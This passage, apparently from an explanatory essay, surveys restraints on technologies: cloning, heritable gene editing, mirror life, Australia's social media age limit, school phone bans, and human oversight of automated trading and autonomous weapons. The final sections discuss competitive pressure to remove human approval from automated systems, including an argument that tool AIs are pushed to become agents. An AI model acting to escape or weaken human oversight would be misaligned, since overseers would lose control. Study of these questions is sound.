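Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, weaken that defence because laypeople there were able to handle the technical question. In 1976 the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend the riskier experiments while a board of residents studied them. None of the members was a molecular biologist. After months of hearings, the board let the work proceed with a few precautions beyond those the NIH required.

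### Cloning a person

The birth of Dolly the sheep in Scotland in 1996 raised one of the questions that the Asilomar organisers had set aside. To clone an animal, researchers take the nucleus, which holds nearly all the DNA, from one of its body cells and put it into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed. They then prompt the egg to divide and place the embryo in a surrogate mother. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 such eggs.

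Governments moved quickly to ban the cloning of human beings. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature in January 1998, and in 2001 Britain made it a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Efforts to agree on a worldwide treaty failed because governments disagreed over whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a nonbinding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The United States still has no federal law against reproductive cloning, though some states ban it.

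Nobody has produced a verified human clone. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai reported cloning two macaque monkeys, which took 79 embryos and 21 surrogates. A team that tried this with people would need many egg donors and surrogates, and most of the surrogates would miscarry or never become pregnant.

Barnett and colleagues dismiss the case, arguing that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage. They are largely right. A cloned physicist would need more than twenty years to grow up, and would share the original's genes but not the same teachers, friends or luck. A country that wants more physicists can train or recruit them much sooner. Most infertile couples also had a substitute for cloning in donated eggs and sperm.

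Horse breeding is a rough test of the same idea, because a horse can compete within a few years and few countries forbid cloning one. Polo teams adopted cloning, and in 2016 the Argentine player Adolfo Cambiaso won a major championship riding six clones of a single mare. People evidently use the technique where it brings results soon and the law allows it.

The objection explains why the bans have been easy to keep, but not why governments passed them. Legislators mostly argued that cloning was dangerous for the child and an affront to human dignity, and they would presumably have made the same arguments if cloning had been more useful. The case of human cloning cannot show whether they would have kept the bans in that case.

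### He Jiankui and the edited babies

CRISPR, the best-known genome editing method, uses a short guide molecule to lead an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA there, and the cell's repair can introduce the change the researcher wants or an unwanted one. Doctors already treat sickle cell disease by editing patients' body cells, and the patients' children do not inherit these changes. Edits to an embryo can be heritable because they can reach every cell, including the future eggs or sperm.

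In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A third child with edited genes was born later. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV needs to enter cells, because the fathers carried the virus. Clinics could already protect such children by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed them to risks for very little benefit.

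A Chinese court found that He and two colleagues had forged ethical approval, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China's rules had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003 but set no serious penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. The government added a specific crime to the criminal code in 2021.

He Jiankui's case shows the limits of a profession's self-restraint. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and at least one knew of the pregnancy, but none alerted the authorities. In 1974, by contrast, the people who could do the risky experiments had publicly agreed not to do them. Publicity worked better in Russia in 2019, when the biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples. The health ministry called the plan premature, and he did not go ahead.

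Most governments that have a policy forbid what He Jiankui did. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Seventy-five of these prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly allowed it. Countries agreed much less about editing embryos that stay in the laboratory. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, 23 prohibited it, 11 permitted it, 56 had no policy and six had an unclear one.

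The center, an American watchdog group whose staff helped write the survey, argues that this near-consensus could lead to a global agreement. But the survey counted guidelines as well as laws. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) explain in *Response to Levrier re* that they classified policy texts and did not predict how courts might apply them. China already counted as a country with a prohibition before He's trial. And 31 of the countries surveyed had no prohibition, while a company needs only one such country to work in.

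### A ten-year moratorium and a row of start-ups

In 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists that included Paul Berg called for a moratorium on creating gene-edited babies. In 2020 a commission of the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society was more permissive and set out conditions under which regulators might approve a few uses. In May 2025 three cell and gene therapy organisations, one of them a trade association, called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members mostly develop treatments for people already born. They have expertise in the risks, but they also have reason to fear that a scandal over edited babies would damage their business.

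Companies had begun to enter the field anyway. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive as three American start-ups that were considering pregnancies with gene-edited embryos in 2025. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. According to Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*, Preventive has raised $30 million, with backing from OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and his husband. The company has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says it plans no pregnancies for now and will publish its safety results, good or bad.

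Origin is testing its gene editors on cells from donated embryos. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Nicole and Asaf Ezra, a couple who donated three embryos to the company and have also invested in it. Nicole Ezra has an inherited condition that fills the gut with growths that can turn cancerous, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13.

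Their case shows how far embryo testing can already substitute for editing. Clinics can test embryos and transfer only healthy ones. One copy of the mutation is enough to cause Nicole Ezra's condition, so on average half of her embryos should be free of it. After several rounds of treatment, the Ezras had one healthy embryo, and they lost the pregnancy. If editing worked, they could also use the affected embryos, which would roughly double their chances in each round. Only a few couples, such as those in which both partners have cystic fibrosis, can expect no healthy embryos.

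A much larger market would open if editing could make children taller or cleverer. Tie told NPR that she has no interest in that, but Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, thinks the companies are really in the business of improving babies. Other firms already sell tests that rank embryos by predicted height and IQ, so some parents would pay for such edits. Editing is still far from meeting that demand, because thousands of genes each have a tiny effect on either trait.

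### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars, which help to make up DNA. Mirror life would be an organism made wholly of the opposite forms, some of which chemists can already build. It could only be created in a laboratory. Evolution cannot produce it from existing life because all the molecules would have to be reversed at once, as WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains.

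In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. They reasoned that immune systems, viruses and antibiotics mostly depend on the shape of a bacterium's molecules, so they might not work against a mirror bacterium. It could feed on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. If it escaped, it might infect people, animals and crops, with little in nature to limit its numbers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) quotes their recommendation that research "with the goal of creating mirror bacteria not be permitted" and that funders refuse to pay for it.

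Some of the 38 had earlier wanted to build mirror organisms themselves. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to design and build mirror cells. Chinese and European agencies funded related work. No group is now known to be trying to build a mirror cell.

The danger of mirror bacteria is still partly conjecture. Simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against them, but the evidence that the bacteria would evade the immune system is weaker. Researchers can safely test parts of the argument, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. But they would have to make a whole mirror bacterium to test how it would spread, which rules out the method Rowe and Martin used with their mice.

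Scientific bodies have responded to the prospect of mirror life mostly with statements. Participants at a 2025 meeting at Asilomar, fifty years after the original conference there, signed an appeal not to create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not be severely dangerous. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and in March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers urged governments to agree on limits well before anyone could build a mirror organism.

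Several funders in the United States said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life, while Britain's main public funder only added mirror biology to its list of research that could be misused. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, forbids federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to report forbidden work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government could not stop privately funded work unless Congress acted, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that no binding worldwide ban exists.

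Scientists agree much less about the steps towards a mirror organism. They mainly disagree about the mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would build mirror proteins. It could make long-lasting drugs cheaply, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell. Some scientists want to ban it. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Uranium enrichment poses much the same problem because the machines that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb.

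Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, draw a more hopeful comparison with nuclear weapons. Diplomats began discussing the bomb only after the United States used it, whereas mirror bacteria are probably at least ten years away. The bomb also gave its owners power, while mirror bacteria seem to offer little to anyone. Their clearest use would be making mirror molecules, which chemists can already make in other ways. As a weapon, they would be just as likely to kill the attacker's own population and crops.

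### Who could break the rules, and who would notice

How long each of these restraints can last depends partly on what a violator would gain and partly on how many people could try to violate it without being detected.

| Technology | Gain from breaking the rules | How visible a violation would be | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Faster discoveries and new drugs | Low outside the laboratory, high among colleagues | A few dozen laboratories at first, then thousands |
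| Reproductive cloning | A child with one person's genes | Moderate: many surrogates, and a DNA test would reveal the clone | A skilled team with a large supply of eggs |
| Heritable editing | A child without a particular disease, perhaps later an enhanced one | Very low: the child looks like any other | A fertility clinic with an editing specialist |
| Mirror bacteria | Scientific fame; little practical use | Fairly high while the work is under way | A large, well-funded programme |

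Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that a concerted effort to create mirror bacteria would cost $500 million to $1 billion. Few organisations could pay that, and most of those would have to justify the expense. A determined state could still hide it, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme, and the price will fall. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the UN's advisers warned that continued progress could widen the range of people able to try.

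Before he co-founded Preventive, Harrington estimated that embryo editing could cost as little as a few thousand dollars per embryo. If 3,000 clinics could do it, and each independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of abstaining in a given year, the chance that all of them abstained would be only about 5 per cent. Yet no edited births except He Jiankui's have come to light, so either very few clinics have the skill, or the law and professional disgrace deter nearly all of them. A clinic that kept quiet might also have escaped notice, whereas He became known because he wanted the credit.

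AI Impacts lists human genetic engineering as a plausible but uninvestigated case of people passing up a technology despite strong incentives. The evidence so far suggests that the incentives have been weak. Scientists did not give up recombinant DNA, which was expected to yield new drugs within a decade, but they and their governments have given up cloning and mirror life, which offered little benefit. If heritable editing becomes safe, it will be a better test, because a family would see the benefit within a year and rich parents might fear that other people's children would get ahead.

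Since 2015 Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to consider any trial that involves edited embryos, but the ban is a clause in the yearly spending law and lapses unless Congress renews it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the clause out of a draft, and the full committee put it back a few weeks later. Tie hopes that Origin's data will persuade Congress to drop the clause.

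## Phones and social media for children

Human cloning was easy to ban partly because nobody depended on it. Australia, by contrast, tried to restrict social media when most children were already using it. In one survey in late 2025, 85.9 per cent of Australian children aged 10 to 15 had used at least one big platform in the previous four weeks. On 10 December 2025, Australia became the first country to set a minimum age of 16 for holding a social media account. Its online safety regulator, Julie Inman Grant, said in eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* that the reform was "unwinding 20 years of entrenched social media practices". Australia acted at what the Collingridge dilemma describes as the late stage, when a technology is hard to change.

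### The collective trap

A 13-year-old who deletes Snapchat while her friends keep it misses their jokes and their plans for Saturday. She may sensibly keep her account even if she wishes that nobody in her class had the app, and her friends may all feel the same way. This is a collective trap, in which people use a product because others use it, although they would prefer that it did not exist.

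The trap is a kind of takeover by dependence, but it differs from dependence on the car. Suburban residents can't give up driving until shops move closer to them, whereas a school class could leave Snapchat in a day if everyone left together. An Amish district that removes telephones from its houses escapes the trap this way, because no family has to give up its telephone alone.

Companies can profit from making the trap worse. TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads. Such restrictions attract users by making it more unpleasant to stay away, even if they don't improve the product.

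### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured the trap in experiments with American college students in the summer of 2023. They asked each student how much money it would take to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. A computer then drew a random offer, and students picked for the study received it if it was higher than the amount they had named. Students had no reason to exaggerate, because asking for too much could only lose them a deal they wanted.

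The economists then changed what the other students would do. The table gives the average answers of people who used each app.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| The student quits after the other participants have been offered money to quit | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| All participants at the university quit together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

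Students who wanted to be paid $55 to quit TikTok on their own would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. Compared with a campus without TikTok, the average user was $24 worse off with the app around and would have been $79 worse off as the only person without it, so joining was the better of two bad choices. About 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would have preferred that the app not exist. Students who answered the same questions about navigation apps wanted those to exist, so a general dislike of phones cannot explain the result.

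The samples were small, with 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, and they were not typical. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users the economists approached agreed to take part. Among those who refused the Instagram study, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, against 57 per cent of those who accepted. Weighting the two groups by size puts the share of all Instagram users who would prefer this at a little under half, which is still remarkable for a product people use every day.

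The TikTok answers are harder to reconcile. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 33 per cent of TikTok users would prefer to live in a world without it, though 60 per cent put a negative value on having it on campus for the next four weeks. Perhaps many students wanted a month's break from TikTok but did not want it abolished. All the students were adults, and nobody has run the same experiment with 13-year-olds, who may fear exclusion more. Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that organises shared breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

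### Whom the Australian law binds

The law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts, and neither children nor their parents face a penalty. The regulator, eSafety, named ten platforms that it thought the law covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Messaging services such as WhatsApp are exempt. Children may still watch anything a platform shows to people who are not logged in, including a large amount of content on YouTube.

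A platform is not allowed to rely only on the birthday a user enters. It can estimate the user's age from a photograph of their face, check an identity document, or infer their age from how they use the account. If it asks for a government document, it must also offer another method.

The maximum fine was originally A$49.5 million. The government has since raised it to A$109.2 million and given eSafety the power to demand documents and question employees, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. To win a case, eSafety must show that a platform lacked suitable systems, since finding some children on the platform does not prove a breach. In October 2026, eSafety was preparing to sue Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

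### Five million accounts and few departures

Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and more than 300,000 others by the following March, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of these accounts must have been duplicates or inactive. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in December 2026 that it had removed 1,536,000 accounts in the law's first year.

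Far fewer children left. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the law took effect until March–April 2026.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
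| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Agreed that children without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

After Australia's under-16 ban, daily social media use barely fell, from roughly 60 to 58 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Most Aussie teens still on social media 3 months after under-16 ban*. Similarly, a British study found that 85 per cent of Australians aged 12 to 15 were still on social media after three months, as South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026) reported.

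Most children who kept an account did so without much effort. Half said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 18 per cent said it had guessed their age wrongly. About 37 per cent had listed themselves as 16 or older. Few used a VPN, which disguises a user's location. eSafety also found that some platforms let children repeat the same age check until they passed.

These failures are mostly due to platforms not trying hard enough, which fines might correct. Others will be harder to fix, because cameras can't reliably distinguish a child of fifteen and a half from one who has just turned 16. The regulator also has an interest in blaming the platforms, since doing so defends its own scheme, although Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the evaluation and reviewed it.

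Parents knew less about their children's social media use than they thought. In a separate survey early in 2026, parents reported a much larger fall in account ownership, from 49.7 to 31.3 per cent. But among the families that eSafety followed, the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23 to 33 per cent. Some children had probably kept using it without telling their parents.

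The experiment with American students suggests that a limit most children evade could leave those who obey it worse off than no limit at all. Being left out hurts more when more people stay on social media, so a child who obeys the rule while four-fifths of her classmates ignore it suffers nearly all the harm of leaving and gets little of the benefit.

The answers about what other children do are more encouraging. Children's belief that everyone is on social media fell further than their use of it did, and the share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 23 to 17 per cent. People stay in a collective trap because of what they expect others to do, so expectations could change before behaviour does. The change in expectations could also fade once children notice that their friends are still on social media.

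Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, their offline activities or their problems with online use, and 65 per cent said the law had not affected them. These results provide almost no evidence about whether leaving social media benefits children, because most of those surveyed had not left. The survey also had no comparison group, and it compared the last weeks of one school year with the first term of the next. The evaluation will run for two years, but it can measure the benefits of the policy only if the platforms start to enforce it.

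### Phone bans in schools

Schools can enforce restrictions much more easily, since a teacher can see a phone or collect it at the door. By early 2026, 34 American states and the District of Columbia prohibited or restricted phones in schools, and about 40 per cent of the world's education systems had bans by the end of 2024, according to Bursztyn and colleagues. A school ban also reduces the pressure to be online because others are, at least for a few hours a day, since nobody in the room is online.

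Studies of school phone bans have found small effects on learning or none. Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy compared 91 English secondary schools that had banned phones in different years. After a ban, exam results rose by about 6 per cent of a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil up two or three places in a group of 100. The weakest pupils gained about twice as much, and the strongest gained nothing. Most of those bans began before smartphones were common. When Dany Kessel and colleagues repeated the analysis in Sweden, they found no effect on results and could rule out even small gains.

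The study with the strongest design is a randomised trial by Alp Sungu and colleagues with nearly 17,000 college students in India, some of whom had to hand in their phones before class. Those students' grades rose by 8.6 per cent of a standard deviation, again mostly among weaker students. Their wellbeing did not change significantly, and they reported slightly more fear of missing out. Yet they became more supportive of such rules than the other students, which suggests that people may object less to new limits on a familiar technology once they have tried them.

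Evidence on the wellbeing of schoolchildren is thinner. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English schools, 20 of which restricted phones, and found no difference in mental wellbeing between pupils at schools with and without restrictions. Pupils at schools with restrictions used their phones less during the school day but not clearly less over the whole week. However, the study compared pupils at only one point in time, and schools with unhappier pupils may have been quicker to adopt strict rules.

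Sara Abrahamsson found a very different result in Norway, where middle schools introduced bans in different years. After a ban, girls' visits to specialists for psychological symptoms fell by about 60 per cent, and bullying declined. That is a surprisingly large effect from removing phones for part of the day, and it needs to be replicated elsewhere before anyone bases policy on it. So schools can enforce a phone ban, and it probably helps weaker students a little, but it has not been shown to make children happier.

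### Privacy, speech and the evidence of harm

An age limit for children affects adults too, because a platform has to check every user's age to find the children. The Australian law requires companies to destroy information they collect for an age check once they have used it, and platforms can judge many users' ages from data they already hold. But when users submit identity documents, somebody has to keep them at least briefly. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity photographs of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age.

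Reddit has challenged Australia's social media ban in the country's High Court. In November 2026 a government lawyer defended the ban as a modest and justified curb on political expression, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. A 15-year-old can still read much of Reddit without an account but cannot post. Teenagers who organise a school strike or look for others with a rare illness therefore lose more than those who only watch videos. American courts give speech stronger protection. In 2025 federal judges struck down laws in Arkansas and Ohio that required parents' consent for a child to open an account.

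Critics also expect children to move to worse platforms. eSafety found that children were using messaging services and online games more often, and that the share using Pinterest, which was not on its list, rose from 17 to 22 per cent. Messaging is arguably a good substitute, since it keeps friends in touch without an endless feed of strangers' videos, much as the Amish builders' black-box phone only makes calls. A small site with no moderators would be a bad substitute. The shifts so far are modest, but only a modest number of children have had to find an alternative.

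The most basic objection is that nobody has shown social media to be harmful enough to justify a ban. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their wellbeing. Defenders of the ban answer that such averages can hide serious harm to a minority, and that surveys cannot separate cause from effect. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 and found that their happiness rose by about 0.09 standard deviations.

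That experiment removed individuals from a network that others kept using, so it could not measure the effect of a whole community going without it. Luca Braghieri and colleagues came closer by studying Facebook's arrival at one American college after another between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by a similar amount when their college gained access. Both effects are real but small, and both were measured in adults using an older kind of platform.

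The collective trap is an argument for a limit even without proof of illness. If most users would prefer that nobody had the product, a rule that binds everyone gives them an outcome they cannot get by acting alone. But Australia's Parliament set the limit for children, who did not choose for themselves as the students in the experiment did. About two-thirds of parents support the age limit, but eSafety has not yet asked the children whether they do.

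iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government compares the limit to a minimum drinking age. Many teenagers drink anyway, but the rule can still be worth having if it delays or reduces their drinking. The comparison helps answer the complaint that some children evade the limit. It is less useful for judging harm, because doctors know far more about what alcohol does to a 14-year-old than about what TikTok does.

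### Who has followed Australia

Countries face little competitive pressure to let children use social media. A country that keeps its 14-year-olds off Instagram loses no territory and little wealth, and the platforms bear most of the commercial loss. That makes it easier for other governments to copy Australia's restrictions than to give up a weapon or a source of energy.

Several countries have begun to follow Australia in restricting children's use of social media. Denmark's government and other parties agreed in November 2025 on a minimum age of 15, with an exception for younger teenagers whose parents consent. The French National Assembly voted in January 2026 for a ban below 15. The European Commission is working on rules for the whole European Union, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Social Media-Verbot* (2026). In the United States, nine states had passed laws on minors' use of social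 media by late 2025, but most were much less strict than Australia's, for example requiring parental permission or limiting personalised feeds.

In October 2025 Estonia refused to sign a declaration in which most EU governments called for stronger age checks and considered a common minimum age. Its ministers preferred to enforce existing data protection law and teach children to use the internet well, and they doubted that a ban would keep determined teenagers off social media.

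## Human control of automated weapons and trading

Australia's age limit restricts who may use a technology, but armies and stockbrokers have already adopted systems that can fire or trade by themselves, and their problem is how to stay in charge of them. The most obvious safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who must approve an automated system's action before it takes effect. But approval takes time, and in both fields a rival may gain an advantage by skipping it.

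### What a human step costs

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. His law is usually written as a formula:

S = 1/(h + (1 − h)/k)

Here h is the share of the original time that the human step takes, k is the speedup of the rest, and S is the speedup of the whole process. Suppose a trade takes two seconds, one for software to find it and one for a person to approve it, so that h = 0.5. Software that works ten times faster cuts the total to 1.1 seconds. Even with infinitely fast software, approval would still take one second, so the process can never become more than twice as fast. If approval takes a tenth of the original time, the process can become at most ten times as fast.

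| Human share of the original time | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| h = 0.1 | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| h = 0.01 | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

The pressure to remove human approval grows as the rest of the system gets faster. If approval initially takes 10 per cent of the total time and every other step becomes 100 times faster, approval then takes 92 per cent. A rival with the same software and no approval step would finish about twelve times sooner. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* uses Amdahl's law to argue that competition favours AI that acts by itself.

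The formula measures only speed. A firm making bad trades will lose money faster if it speeds up, and in many jobs saving a second is of little benefit. People can also reduce h while staying in the loop, such as by approving a plan that covers a thousand trades. In close combat, a fixed deadline can matter more than average speed. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in about seven seconds, so a sailor who needs ten seconds to approve a shot would be too late.

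### Supervisors who lose the skill to intervene

A person who is too slow to approve every action might still watch the machine and step in when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied this arrangement in industrial plants and on flight decks, and argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away the easy parts of an operator's job and makes the hard parts harder. Skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may handle it like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when the process is behaving abnormally and requires more skill than usual.

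Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, anyone who must check its decisions as it makes them has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

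An Air France crew faced this kind of emergency over the Atlantic in June 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Flying has nevertheless become much safer since airlines automated it, so Bainbridge's argument is a poor reason to reject automation, but it does give reason to doubt that having a supervisor is enough to make a system safe.

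Her remedies depend on how fast a process can fail. If operators have minutes to respond, regular practice on a simulator can keep up their skills. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If the process can fail within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

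### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, people monitoring the systems at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, saw a problem start and made it worse. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs the events.

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg, unused since 2003, was still on its servers. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of the router's eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg.

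When the market opened, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders that Knight had already completed. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second. It bought $3.5 billion more of some shares than Knight wanted and sold $3.15 billion more of others. Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

Before the opening, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. They were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. Senior employees noticed large positions building up as trading began, but their monitoring program displayed no limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

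For those 45 minutes Knight suffered a takeover by action, although the software had no purpose of its own. The staff could have disconnected the router at any time, but an off switch is of little use if nobody knows who should use it. According to the SEC, the staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect the router.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. The limit could have saved the firm, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

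### Limits that need no approval

Since 2011 an American rule has required brokers to block orders automatically once they exceed a preset financial limit. Knight was the first firm penalised under the rule and paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013). People choose the limit when they have time to think and a machine enforces it, so a broker can follow the rule and still trade at full speed without anyone approving each trade.

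Exchanges apply the same idea to the whole market with circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large fall. American exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. Trading stops until the next day if the index falls 20 per cent. The breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic.

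A pause can help even if it is too short for anyone to study the problem. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and its price began to rise soon afterwards. Regulators later added pauses for individual shares. These pauses are more relevant to a case like Knight's, because its errors pushed some shares up and others down without crashing the market.

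Badly chosen limits can do harm. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading at a 5 per cent fall and closed the market at 7 per cent. Investors who feared being unable to sell apparently rushed to sell before the market closed. The breaker ended trading early on two of its first four days, but regulators were able to correct the mistake within a week by suspending it. They could also impose one rule on every trader in the market, so nobody gained an advantage by ignoring it, whereas no authority can impose one rule on every army.

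### Weapons that fire by themselves

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once somebody activates it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Autonomous weapons do not necessarily use AI, and many military drones are not autonomous, because a pilot chooses their targets and steers them remotely.

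Navies accepted automatic firing decades ago. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile without a sailor's approval. The crew decides when to put it in automatic mode. Few harmless objects fly towards a warship as fast as a missile, so the crew can control the gun fairly well by limiting where and when it operates.

Keeping a person in the loop did not stop the Patriot, an American air-defence system, from shooting down a British Tornado aircraft in March 2003. The aircraft was returning from Iraq when a Patriot crew in Kuwait fired on it, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. The crew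 could refuse to fire but had little independent information to base a refusal on, much as Bainbridge would have expected.

In Ukraine, jamming has been at least as important as speed in making drones more autonomous. Most small attack drones there began as remote-controlled aircraft, which are useless once an enemy jams the radio link. Engineers on both sides have added software that locks on to a target the pilot has picked and steers the drone over the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The pilot still approves the target, but cannot call off the attack if the link then fails and a civilian walks into view.

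Both armies also have a partial substitute, a drone that trails a thin optical fibre. Jamming does not affect the fibre, so the pilot keeps control until impact, but the spool adds weight and the fibre can snag or break. Drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. It is unknown how many of those drones choose their own targets, because public information often does not show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

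### What American policy requires

The United States has never required a person to approve every shot. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, from 2012, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes the 2023 version. A commander could satisfy this requirement by deciding where to release a weapon and what it may attack. The directive's phrase has no clear definition, and campaigners prefer a stricter standard of "meaningful human control".

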